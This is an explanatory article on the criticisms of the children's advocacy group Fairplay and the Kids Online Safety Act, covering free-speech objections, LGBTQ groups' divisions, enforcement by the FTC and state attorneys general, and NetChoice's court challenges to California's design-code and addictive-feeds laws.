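# Criticisms of Fairplay and its replies: free speech, industry objections and the charge of moral panic

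## Fairplay, the laws it supports and its critics

Fairplay is an American nonprofit, based in Boston, that campaigns against marketing to children and against technology companies' business practices that it considers harmful to children. Its main cause in Congress is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that would require online platforms to protect users under 17. It also wants limits on the AI chatbots that minors use, and it opposes AI toys, which are plush animals, dolls and robots with built-in chatbots that talk with children. All of these positions have drawn opposition. Civil liberties groups and some LGBTQ groups expect the laws it supports to lead to censorship and identity checks. Technology trade associations call such laws unconstitutional and unworkable, and some researchers and policy analysts think the warnings used to justify them go further than the evidence supports.

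### From advertising to AI

Susan Linn, a psychologist, and Alvin Poussaint, a psychiatrist, co-founded Fairplay in 2000 as the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood. It described itself as a coalition of health professionals, educators, advocacy groups and parents who wanted to limit the effect of commercial culture on children. Its early targets were advertisers and companies that sold products to families with promises it thought were unfounded, including makers of videos for babies.

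The organization renamed itself Fairplay in 2021, and its list of opponents has grown since. In a June 2026 statement, Fairplay (2026) described itself as a nonprofit that protects children "from the dangers of Big Tech and AI", while still claiming to be the only organization dedicated to ending marketing to children. A video service that sells advertising earns more the longer a child watches, so a group that began by opposing advertising to children had reason to turn to autoplay and recommendations. It then turned to chatbots. Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, calls the danger they pose to children and teenagers "a growing crisis", and the group's campaign against AI toys extends that concern to much younger children.

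Much of the pressure on Congress comes from bereaved parents. Fairplay works with ParentsSOS, a network of parents who blame social media for their children's deaths. Maurine Molak, one of its founders, lost her 16-year-old son to suicide after he was cyberbullied. She has flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to meet the lawmakers drafting the bill.

### The Kids Online Safety Act, 2022 to 2026

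Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced KOSA in 2022. Their bill centers on a duty of care, a term from negligence law for the obligation to take the care that a reasonable person would take to avoid foreseeable harm to others. A shopkeeper who knowingly leaves oil on the floor has breached that duty, even if no statute specifically forbids it. KOSA would create a similar duty in federal law, requiring platforms to take reasonable care to prevent a list of harms to minors when designing and running their design features, the parts of a service that shape how people use it, such as autoplay or endless scroll.

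Supporters favor such a duty because it doesn't require Congress to foresee every harmful feature. Others worry that it is too open-ended. In The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*, John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed KOSA for five years without taking a side, asked "who's determining what's reasonable and what's not?" Perrino added that the answer can change from one administration to the next.

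The Senate passed KOSA in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, voted against it. The Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), which takes its title from an unrelated bill, carries a speech in which Paul called the duty of care "unprecedented" and the bill a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences". The House never took up the bill. In December 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers had to be sure a duty of care would not lead to violations of free speech. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors had to start again.

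KOSA's sponsors reintroduced it in the Senate on May 14, 2025, with the support of both party leaders there. The new text added a clause that EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* describes as barring the government from enforcing the bill's duty of care on the basis of users' constitutionally protected speech. The clause was a response to the censorship objection, and whether it is adequate is still in dispute.

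On June 29, 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package of children's online safety bills, by 267 votes to 117, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The package contains the House's own version of KOSA, but Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) noted that it omits the duty of care, which House leaders regard as a threat to free speech. Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Unlike the Senate's list, the House's leaves out eating disorders, suicidal behavior, and the depression and anxiety linked to compulsive use.

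Fairplay welcomed the vote as "a valuable step forward" but said it was not enough. An earlier draft of the package had cleared its House committee in March on a party-line vote. Campaigners had feared broad preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, but Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* reports that the June compromise set baseline federal standards and left states free to adopt stricter ones. Golin told The Record that the compromise on preemption "gives you hope that the duty of care can be worked out".

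On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate version of KOSA, which includes the duty of care, by voice vote. Fairplay's *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026) called this version the "most protective, popular, and bipartisan" of the children's online safety bills under consideration. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not" accept the House's text.

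On the public record, neither chamber has given way since. Shortly before Congress broke up for the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Paul blocked it. In early October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) found members of both chambers still describing the duty of care as a red line. Some House members also wanted any final package to include a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Parents kept campaigning too. *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (Hagen, 2026) reported that, after Connecticut secured money from a settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, advocates still wanted KOSA passed quickly. KOSA will lapse again if the two chambers have not agreed by the time the present Congress ends in early January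 2027.

### The AI bills

The Senate Commerce Committee advanced three bills on AI and children on the same day as KOSA, all by voice vote. Its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reproduces remarks in which the chairman, Ted Cruz, summarized the three bills.

- The CHATBOT Act would require family accounts through which parents can oversee a child's use of a chatbot, and parental consent before a teenager opens an account.
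- The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and regulate how long a chatbot may keep and use what a minor has told it.
- The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act would commission a study of the risks of AI toys and a joint plan from two federal agencies. It would not restrict sales.

In a statement that day, Fairplay praised the two chatbot bills and asked for stronger "safety-by-design" rules in the final laws. It did not mention the toy bill, which is far milder than Fairplay's position on AI toys.

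The committee changed these bills too. The Youth AI Privacy Act originally limited a chatbot's memory of its conversations with a child to 30 days. LaCasse reports in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* that Cruz won a 15-13 party-line vote to remove the limit, arguing that parents should be able to choose a different period. Ed Markey, the bill's sponsor, answered that long, highly personalized exchanges can deepen a child's emotional attachment to a chatbot and weaken its safeguards.

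### Free speech, liability and enforcement

Most of the legal argument over KOSA concerns the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits the government, but not private companies, from abridging freedom of speech. A platform can therefore delete a lawful post it dislikes without violating the amendment. However, a law that scares platforms into deleting such posts might well violate it, which is why opponents of KOSA speak of censorship even though the bill does not order anyone to take anything down.

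The First Amendment protects adults' right to receive and share speech online, and minors have speech rights of their own. It can also protect platforms' choices about what to display and in what order. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that none of these rights is absolute and that the outcome of a challenge often depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that single out speech by its content, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law that does not affect speech or another fundamental right needs only a conceivable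 rational basis.

Courts have used more than one of these tests on laws about minors online. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. Some lower courts have applied strict scrutiny to broader limits on minors' access to platforms and struck them down. Others have found that certain limits on design features do not restrict speech. How a court treats KOSA's duty of care would therefore depend largely on whether the judge sees it as a rule about product design or about content. Blumenthal says it is "content neutral", but many of the bill's opponents reply that a platform cannot prevent harms such as eating disorders without deciding which posts a teenager may see.

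Under Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, online services are generally not liable as publishers of what their users post. If someone defames a neighbor on a social network, the neighbor can sue the author of the post but usually not the network. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith. Section 230 has made lawsuits over harmful content very hard to win, which is one reason lawmakers and plaintiffs who want to hold platforms responsible for harm to children have turned to design. In theory, a claim about autoplay concerns what the company built rather than what its users posted. But design and content are hard to separate in practice, because a recommendation system has no effect without posts to recommend.

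Under the KIDS Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could ask courts for civil penalties and for orders to change a company's conduct. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, could sue on behalf of their residents after notifying the FTC. The Senate's KOSA would also rely on both for enforcement. Because presidents appoint the FTC's commissioners and voters elect most attorneys general, the meaning of "reasonable care" would depend partly on who holds office. Critics on the left and the right have both feared how officials they distrust would interpret it.

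### Who objects, and to what

Most of the criticism in this dispute targets bills or claims that Fairplay supports, and only some of it names Fairplay. For example, when the digital rights organization Fight for the Future (2026) condemned the August committee vote, it blamed Congress and did not mention Fairplay. Fight for the Future says it has driven more than 400,000 calls and emails to Congress against KOSA and similar bills. Objections to KOSA's wording are primarily objections to the senators who wrote it, but they also bear on Fairplay because it has specifically asked for the Senate's duty of care and has treated the House's text, which lacks that duty, as insufficient.

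The most persistent opponents have been civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Their main fear is over-removal, in which platforms take down or hide lawful material rather than risk being sued over it. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology says KOSA would let the government "create incentives for censorship". Fight for the Future expects LGBTQ teenagers to suffer most, especially with President Trump's FTC enforcing the law. LGBTQ organizations are divided. CT Mirror (2026) reports that some dropped their opposition after an earlier revision of the bill, while other advocates still believe it could cut vulnerable young people off from services they need.

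The same groups also object on privacy grounds. The EFF argues that platforms could comply only by finding out which users are minors, and so would end up demanding identity documents or face scans from everyone. Both bills state that they do not require age verification, but the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies would verify ages anyway. Days before the House vote, Joe Mullin argued in Techdirt that the KIDS Act, which omits the duty of care, would also push services to check every user's age.

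Trade associations share some of these arguments and add others about cost and feasibility. The two most active are NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include several of the largest internet companies. Both have challenged state laws on minors' internet use in court. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but judges have accepted many of their constitutional arguments. The industry is also divided. In May 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (*Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

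Analysts who favor limited government, such as Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a think tank, also oppose the duty of care. Withrow sees the House leaders' willingness to defy public anger at technology companies as a sign of how extreme the provision is. Golin sees that anger as a reason to expect that a duty of care will eventually pass.

Some psychologists and policy analysts dispute the premise of the whole campaign, arguing that research has not established the harms that advocates attribute to screens and social media. A few call the present alarm a moral panic, meaning public fear out of proportion to the evidence, like earlier fears about comic books and television. This criticism applies most directly to Fairplay because the group itself issued the warnings about baby videos and AI toys, while senators wrote KOSA.

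## The Kids Online Safety Act and the fear of censorship

Critics of KOSA fear that companies would censor content once the government could sue them for failing to protect minors. The sponsors have rewritten the bill's duty of care several times in response, but people on both sides still use arguments that fit an older version better than the current one.

### What the duty of care covers

Under S. 1748, the text that Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced in May 2025, a platform must "exercise reasonable care" when it creates and runs any design feature, so as to prevent or reduce these harms to minors:

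- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviors
- depressive and anxiety disorders, if they have objectively verifiable, clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive use
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
- physical violence, or online harassment so severe, pervasive or offensive that it affects a major part of a minor's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
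- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The platform is responsible for such a harm only if a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen it and that a design feature contributed to it. The bill defines a design feature as anything that encourages minors to visit more often, stay longer or do more on the platform. Examples include infinite scroll, notifications, appearance-altering filters and recommendation systems that draw on users' personal data. Most of the free speech dispute is about recommendation systems, because they work by choosing which posts to show.

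Three clauses limit the duty. A platform need not stop a minor from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content", and it need not block minors' access to information about preventing or mitigating the listed harms. The government may not enforce the duty based on the viewpoints users express in constitutionally protected speech.

That last clause mentions only viewpoint, so it is narrower than some descriptions of it. First Amendment law distinguishes rules that discriminate by viewpoint, such as a ban on posts that praise fasting, from rules that discriminate by subject, such as a ban on all posts about fasting. CT Mirror reports that Blumenthal has said KOSA would not let enforcers sue over content or speech, but the wording is not quite that broad.

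The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the 2025 text with an amended version in August 2026. The Congressional Research Service quotes the same core wording from the new version and describes essentially the same list of harms.

### Who could enforce it

Under the 2025 text of KOSA, state attorneys general could enforce other parts of the bill but not the duty of care. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the committee on the day of its vote, discusses that text but could easily lead readers to think they would enforce the duty too. It describes the duty and then warns that KOSA "empowers attorneys general in states across the country to enforce the bill".

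S. 1748 gives the FTC power to enforce all of the bill's main title, including the duty of care in section 102. State attorneys general may sue only over sections 103 to 105, which cover safeguards for minors, disclosures and transparency reports. A separate clause bars them from treating a breach of the federal duty of care as a violation of their state's consumer protection law. The Congressional Research Service does not discuss who could enforce the duty in the committee's amended version, so the 2025 text remains the clearest guide on this point.

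In its March 2024 analysis, *Why EFF Does Not Think Recent Changes Ameliorate KOSA’s Censorship*, EFF acknowledged that the bill's sponsors had just stopped attorneys general from enforcing its duty of care. It argued that the change was modest because officials could use the bill's safeguards as a proxy. These would require platforms to limit features such as autoplay and notifications for minors, so an official who disliked a site's material on abortion or gender could sue it over its notifications instead.

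This risk is real, and the viewpoint clause doesn't address it because the clause applies only to the duty of care. But it is a smaller risk than the one EFF described in 2026. To win, the attorney general would have to show that the site lacked a required safeguard, and the site could protect itself by adding that safeguard without removing or changing any posts. The duty of care gives companies no such list of required safeguards.

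### How a rule about design could remove speech

Civil liberties groups have made the same basic argument since the bill's first year. EFF's *Opposition to S. 3663’s Threats to Minors’ Privacy and Safety Online* (2022), an open letter to Senate leaders, called the duty of care "vague" and predicted it would force companies to use invasive filtering tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) repeated the warning about filtering a few weeks later in a joint statement with the ACLU, EFF and others.

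Critics fear that companies unsure of their liability would hide lawful posts from minors. Suppose a teenager develops an eating disorder after months of watching diet videos. The FTC could ask why the platform kept recommending them. The company cannot know beforehand which videos a regulator will blame or how much care a court will consider reasonable, and it has too many posts for people to check each one. It loses little by hiding a lawful video from minors, whereas showing the wrong one could bring a federal lawsuit, so the easiest precaution is to filter out the whole subject. Because software often cannot distinguish a post that encourages starvation from one that describes recovering from it, both would disappear.

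EFF supports this with two Supreme Court cases about books. In *Smith v. California*, the Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to possess obscene material, even if he did not know what was in the book. The justices reasoned that a bookseller facing this liability would sell only books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a state commission sent distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people. The distributors stopped circulating them, and the Court held that the commission had violated the First Amendment.

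EFF considers KOSA a greater threat than either, because much of the speech at issue is lawful and platforms host far more of it than any bookshop. The comparison is good on incentives but weaker on the law. The bookseller in *Smith* faced criminal punishment for stocking the wrong book. KOSA sets a more forgiving standard of reasonable care, and the 2025 text adds that the harm must be foreseeable and linked to a design feature. A platform would not automatically be liable for letting a single harmful post through, though EFF's analysis sometimes suggests it would.

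EFF also rejects the claim that a rule about design avoids the First Amendment. It asks what the Court would have said if California had instead punished booksellers for putting certain books in the front window. That rule would govern shop layout, but its purpose would be to keep people from seeing those books. The analogy fits recommendations very well, but not a rule that turns off autoplay for every video regardless of subject. KOSA's duty covers both kinds of feature.

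Critics have also worried that if anxiety counts as a harm, accurate news reporting could look like a cause of it. The ACLU (2023) cited one survey in which 60 percent of young people were very or extremely worried about climate change, and another in which 75 percent of Generation Z called mass shootings a significant source of stress. The 2025 text answers much of this objection because it requires the minor to have a diagnosable disorder related to compulsive use, not just worry about the climate.

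KOSA has not passed, so critics use precedents to predict how companies would respond to it. Fight for the Future's *LGBTQ, reproductive, civil rights groups tell Congress to take their concerns* (2024) compares it to SESTA/FOSTA, a 2018 law that reduced Section 230's protection in cases involving sex trafficking. EFF says that even politicians who first championed that law now accept that it put victims in more danger without reducing online trafficking. Unlike SESTA/FOSTA, however, KOSA explicitly leaves Section 230 unchanged.

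Instagram's own rules are more useful evidence of how platforms would respond to KOSA's duty of care. Its owner, Meta, lets people post about their struggles with suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but its policy, as quoted by EFF, is "not to recommend this content" and to make it harder to find. This suggests that large platforms would probably hide sensitive subjects from teenagers, as critics predict. Meta adopted the policy without KOSA, which suggests that some of this hiding will continue whether or not the bill passes. EFF expects smaller sites, which cannot afford such filtering, to be more likely to block minors altogether.

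The objection also comes from outside the left. In *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026), David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Senate bill "a dangerous assault on free speech" because it would let the government define protected content as dangerous to minors.

### Why LGBTQ groups disagree

LGBTQ groups feared that officials hostile to them would decide what harms children. Many signed the November 2022 open letter that CDT, EFF and Fight for the Future organized. Fight for the Future's *The poorly drafted “Kids Online Safety Act” would make kids less safe* (2022) reported more than 90 signers, including GLAAD, GLSEN and several statewide equality groups. Axios' *Human rights, LGBTQ+ organizations oppose Kids Online Safety Act* described their concern that "over-moderation" would cut young people off from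 sex education and LGBTQ resources. They also feared that the bill's parental tools would expose 15- and 16-year-olds to surveillance at home.

Some of the bill's supporters added to opponents' concerns. In a video that circulated in 2023, Blackburn spoke about protecting children from transgender influence in the culture shortly before she brought up KOSA. Her office later said the two statements were separate, according to The 19th's *Why some LGBTQ groups oppose the current Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). That may well be true, but opponents had heard one of the bill's two lead sponsors express the hostility they feared.

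The sponsors narrowed the bill in 2023. According to Axios' *Advocates split on kids online safety bill LGBTQ+ impact* (2023), they tied the duty to specific harms made worse by platforms' designs and algorithms, and added protection for searches and for medical and support resources. Some LGBTQ organizations became neutral. One national group told Axios that it no longer saw a reason to oppose the bill, and that what platforms' algorithms feed LGBTQ teenagers contributes to their high risk of suicide. CDT's Emma Llansó was unconvinced and contrasted "what the bill says on its face" with what would happen in practice.

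In Fight for the Future's *Civil rights groups reaffirm opposition to KOSA* (June 2023), a coalition accused Fairplay of "a stunning display of disinformation" for presenting the bill as good for LGBTQ youth. The coalition said that far-right supporters of the bill had repeatedly stated that they intended to use it against LGBTQ content.

The largest shift came in February 2024, when the sponsors took enforcement of the duty away from state attorneys general. The Washington Blade named seven groups that then dropped their opposition: GLAAD, GLSEN, the Human Rights Campaign, PFLAG National, the National Center for Lesbian Rights, the National Center for Transgender Equality and the Trevor Project. At least four of them had signed the 2022 letter. The seven told Blumenthal that his changes "significantly mitigate the risk" of someone misusing the bill to suppress LGBTQ resources (quoted in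 Windy City Times, 2024). The 19th found that more than 20 other LGBTQ groups remained opposed, many of them in states where legislators were trying to restrict LGBTQ people's rights.

Those groups had reason to fear their state attorneys general, and leaving enforcement of the duty to the FTC looked like a safeguard while President Biden's appointees ran the agency. President Trump's appointees have run it since 2025. In July 2025 the FTC held a workshop on what it called the dangers of gender-affirming care for minors, and afterward asked the public for evidence of false claims about such care. That inquiry concerned medical treatment rather than teenagers' posts, but it shows that the agency treats gender-affirming care as a consumer protection issue. Markey (2026), in *Markey statement on Commerce Committee markup of KOSA*, said his fear that officials could turn KOSA against LGBTQ youth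 was "especially heightened" because the Trump FTC was "targeting trans kids".

LGBTQ groups were still divided in August 2026, according to CT Mirror. The seven groups' 2024 letter is now weak evidence for either side, because it concerned an earlier draft and a different FTC, and came before the viewpoint clause was added. KOSA's list of harms does not include gender identity or sexuality. To act against support for transgender teenagers, the FTC would have to connect a design feature to a listed harm, such as a diagnosable anxiety disorder related to compulsive use. If it pursued only posts that affirmed transgender identity and ignored posts that condemned it, it would be enforcing the duty by viewpoint, and the viewpoint clause offers some protection against that.

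### Fairplay's legal analysis

Fairplay gave its fullest reply in late 2023, before most of these amendments. Its policy counsel, Haley Hinkle, argued in *Our legal analysis of the Kids Online Safety Act* that widespread censorship was "highly unlikely". She was replying in part to a claim in the June 2023 coalition letter that KOSA would eliminate the benefits of online information and community "for all LGBTQ youth". She called the claim hyperbolic, and it was, because the bill already protected searches.

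Hinkle mainly argued that the duty concerns what companies build. Her examples include the AI chatbots that Snapchat and Meta offered to young users, Meta's virtual reality service for teenagers, endless scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms. Companies would have to examine how such products contribute to the listed harms and take reasonable steps to reduce those harms. She argued that the duty does not depend on whether a particular post exists, and that critics had given no reason to assume companies would respond by removing whole categories of content.

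Later amendments strengthened this reply. The bill Hinkle analyzed applied the duty to the design and operation of "any product, service, or feature". The 2025 text applies it only to design features that contribute to the harm. The reply is persuasive for chatbots, scrolling and autoplay, but much less so for recommendation algorithms, which Hinkle included in the same list. A company can slow down an endless feed without considering what is in it, but to keep its algorithm from recommending too many posts about eating disorders, it has to identify those posts.

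She also relied on the exception for searches, which has survived with almost the same wording. It protects a teenager who knows what to look for, but it does not clearly cover material that people see without asking for it, which is much of what appears on social media. EFF adds that a minor may find a drug recovery forum by searching and then come across discussions there that the minor did not search for. It is unclear how far the original search would protect the forum.

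Hinkle then considered a hypothetical state attorney general who ignored the bill's purpose and claimed that LGBTQ content caused anxiety or depression. She answered that "the overwhelming weight of scientific research" links access to gender- and identity-affirming health care with better mental health among LGBTQ minors. This is the weakest part of her analysis, because the four studies she cites concern hormones and other gender-affirming care, while the official's claim is about posts and videos. A study of teenagers' use of LGBTQ communities online would have been more relevant.

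Finally, she argued that the courts would stop such a case. She cited three federal rulings from 2023 to show how rigorously judges examine child safety and technology laws under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has since upheld the Texas law at issue in one of them. She added that Section 230 would prevent the official from holding a platform liable as the publisher of its users' posts.

The sponsors have since made an abusive case harder to bring. State attorneys general can no longer enforce the duty of care, so they could not bring the case Hinkle imagined, and the viewpoint clause gives platforms another defense against the FTC. One remaining problem is that Fairplay itself has argued in court that the First Amendment and Section 230 do not give platforms blanket protection for their design choices. Hinkle's distinction between liability for a post and liability for a company's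 own conduct is coherent, but an official who wanted to suppress a subject would have a strong reason to present the case as one about recommendations, where Fairplay wants platforms to have less protection.

The other problem is that a company decides what to show teenagers long before a judge decides whether the FTC has gone too far. Even if its lawyers expect to win after two years of litigation, the company may prefer to hide the material and avoid the case. Hinkle's confidence in the courts therefore answers the fear that the government would win a censorship case, but not EFF's prediction that companies would remove speech "well in advance of a young person seeing it". None of the amendments fully answers that prediction either, since they restrict the government and leave companies free to be as cautious as they like.

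### A recovery forum, found and recommended

In a hypothetical forum for people recovering from eating disorders, most posts are supportive, but some describe relapses in detail, including weights and calorie counts. S. 1748 would exempt a nonprofit that ran the forum on its own site. If the forum were instead a group on a large commercial social network, the bill would cover the network.

If a 15-year-old searches the network for "eating disorder recovery" and reads the group she finds, the network has no duty to stop her. She searched deliberately and is looking for information about mitigating a listed harm, so two exceptions apply. The position is less clear if she joins and the network starts sending her alerts about new posts, because notifications are a design feature and she did not request each post. The network could reduce its risk by turning the alerts off by default, which would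 leave the group fully available to her.

Now suppose that she never searches. She watches exercise videos, and the network's algorithm recommends the group based on her viewing. The recommendation system is a design feature, so the search exception no longer helps. The exception for recovery resources may not help much either. Under that exception, the network need not keep her from such resources, but it can stop recommending the group without preventing her from visiting it. The FTC would have to decide whether an eating disorder was a foreseeable result and whether the recommendation contributed to it.

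The network might have a good defense, because most of the forum helps people recover and reasonable care does not mean eliminating every risk. It could also try to recommend the supportive discussions and hold back posts with calorie counts, but that takes expert judgment and might go wrong. Removing the entire subject from teenagers' recommendations is simpler, and the viewpoint clause would not prevent the network from doing so, because it restricts only the government.

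A teenager who searched for the forum could still read it, but one who did not know that such forums existed, or had not yet recognized that she was ill, would be less likely to find it. She would also be less likely to see the posts about weights and calories, which is the kind of protection Fairplay wants from the duty of care.

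## Industry lawsuits, age checks and the cost of compliance

KOSA has never become law, so no court has ruled on its duty of care. But California has passed two laws that resemble parts of it, and NetChoice has challenged both. The results so far partly support both NetChoice and Fairplay, though often for reasons that were neither group's main argument.

### California's design code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It covers businesses above a certain size whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. Each business had to report on how its data practices might harm children, taking account of algorithms, autoplay and harmful content, and then reduce the risks. It also had to estimate the ages of child users or give every user the privacy protections meant for children. The act also prohibited using a child's personal information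 in ways the business had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being, and it limited dark patterns, which are interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose. The maximum penalty was $7,500 per child for an intentional violation.

NetChoice sued before the code took effect. MediaPost reported that NetChoice called the code "a direct regulation of speech masquerading as a privacy law". On September 18, 2023, federal district judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed that the code probably violated the First Amendment and issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the lawsuit continues.

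That December, Fairplay and 12 allies, including the Facebook whistleblowers Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, filed a friend-of-the-court brief with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Their lawyers, Han, Lin and Baum (2023), argued in *Brief of Fairplay et al. Amici Curiae in Support of Defendant-Appellant* that the code regulates "data capitalism", the business of extracting people's personal data and selling services based on it, and that large technology companies are "not in the market of speech". They compared the required reports with 24 federal reporting rules, on subjects such as toxic chemical releases and airport tarmac delays, and warned that Freeman's reasoning could "swallow up nutrition labels".

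The comparison is weak, because a factory reporting a chemical release only has to state what it released, whereas California wanted companies to judge whether material on their services might harm children. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction against the reporting requirement, the provision Fairplay's brief had defended at greatest length. Judge Milan Smith found that the factors companies had to assess "require consideration of content or proxies for content", and rejected California's argument that the rule was only about managing data.

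The same ruling lifted most of the rest of the injunction because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to block a law as a whole, not only as it applies to one company. The Supreme Court had just made such challenges harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* by requiring challengers to establish everything the law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the legitimate ones. NetChoice had concentrated on social media companies rather than addressing everything the law covers.

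Freeman blocked the whole code again in 2025, this time because she thought its definition of a service "likely to be accessed by children" depended on content. Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, disagreed. He reasoned that a business can learn from audience data that children use its service, and that the code might also cover ride-hailing or payment apps that publish little or nothing. He also lifted the injunction against the age-estimation provision, but kept blocking the limits on data use and dark patterns because they were too vague. "Materially detrimental" could mean anything from financial exploitation to "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings", and a company with millions of young users might be liable for one child's reaction.

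Many of the code's provisions took effect on April 3, 2026, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Fairplay therefore got much of what it wanted, but mainly because NetChoice had not proved enough, and the case continues. The court did not accept that regulating data practices falls outside the First Amendment.

The ruling on the reports is a greater threat to KOSA because the bill's duty of care would also require companies to identify and reduce risks to minors, and some of those risks come from content. The vagueness ruling is less of a threat because KOSA lists specific harms, such as eating disorders, while California's law referred broadly to a child's "well-being".

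### Addictive feeds and the 2026 trials

California's second law, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024, has fared better in court. It bars platforms from giving minors feeds personalized with their data unless a parent consents. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a different Ninth Circuit panel left most of the law in force. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for the panel that an algorithm is more likely to count as protected speech the more it carries out human editorial directions, while an algorithm that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive".

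Nelson upheld a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default, but not one that hides the number of likes on a post. He considered the like-count rule content-based because it stops a platform from telling users a particular fact. The trial court had already blocked the law's limits on notifications, and California did not appeal that ruling.

Nelson also held that NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf without more evidence about how each member's algorithm works. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then brought their own challenge. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He wrote that a platform makes a value judgment when it bans self-harm content, but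 not when it shows cat videos because its software predicts a user will watch them. In September, the companies were still asking an appeals court to block the law, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

These judges do not draw the line where Fairplay does. Courts have blocked rules on like counts and notifications, which are plainly design features, but have so far left in place limits on personalized feeds, which choose the posts people see. California's feed rule is easier to defend than KOSA's duty of care because it applies whatever the posts are about. If a platform demoted diet videos to prevent eating disorders, it would be making the kind of value judgment that Davila considered expressive. His reasoning therefore strongly supports KOSA's safeguards, such as letting minors opt out of personalized recommendations,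 but gives much weaker support for applying the duty of care to recommendations.

Lawsuits under existing law have also put platform design before the courts. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) mentions recent cases that social media companies lost in New Mexico and California. *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning'* (Mackiewicz, 2026) reports that in August Meta settled claims that it had deliberately designed Instagram and Facebook to foster addictive behavior in teenagers and had misled the public about their safety. That month the Ninth Circuit also turned away a Meta appeal in the federal addiction litigation. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports the court's view that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued.

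Fairplay has long argued that companies should have to answer for their designs in court, and some now do. However, a settlement sets no legal precedent, and Meta can still raise Section 230 as a defense.

### The rulings Fairplay relied on

The three 2023 rulings that Hinkle cited as a safeguard against censorship have since fared differently.

- ***Free Speech Coalition v. Colmenero.*** A Texas judge had blocked a law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2025, under the name *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. It held that age checks place only an "incidental burden" on adults' access to material that is obscene for minors, and that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid them.
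- ***NetChoice v. Griffin.*** An Arkansas judge had blocked a state law on minors' use of social media. The same court ruled against the law again in March 2025, finding that its definition of a social media platform was based on content.
- ***Junior Sports Magazines v. Bonta.*** The Ninth Circuit had ruled against a California law that restricted gun advertising attractive to minors. That precedent appears to stand.

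The Texas decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, so it does not mean that an official could use KOSA to suppress LGBTQ content. But it makes Hinkle's general confidence in the courts look less secure. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio in a case over its law restricting minors on social media. In *Netchoice stories*, their running coverage for Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis blame that ruling on moral panic and had warned that the Texas decision would be extended beyond pornography. The Texas decision also helps Fairplay politically, since it weakens the constitutional objection to age checks.

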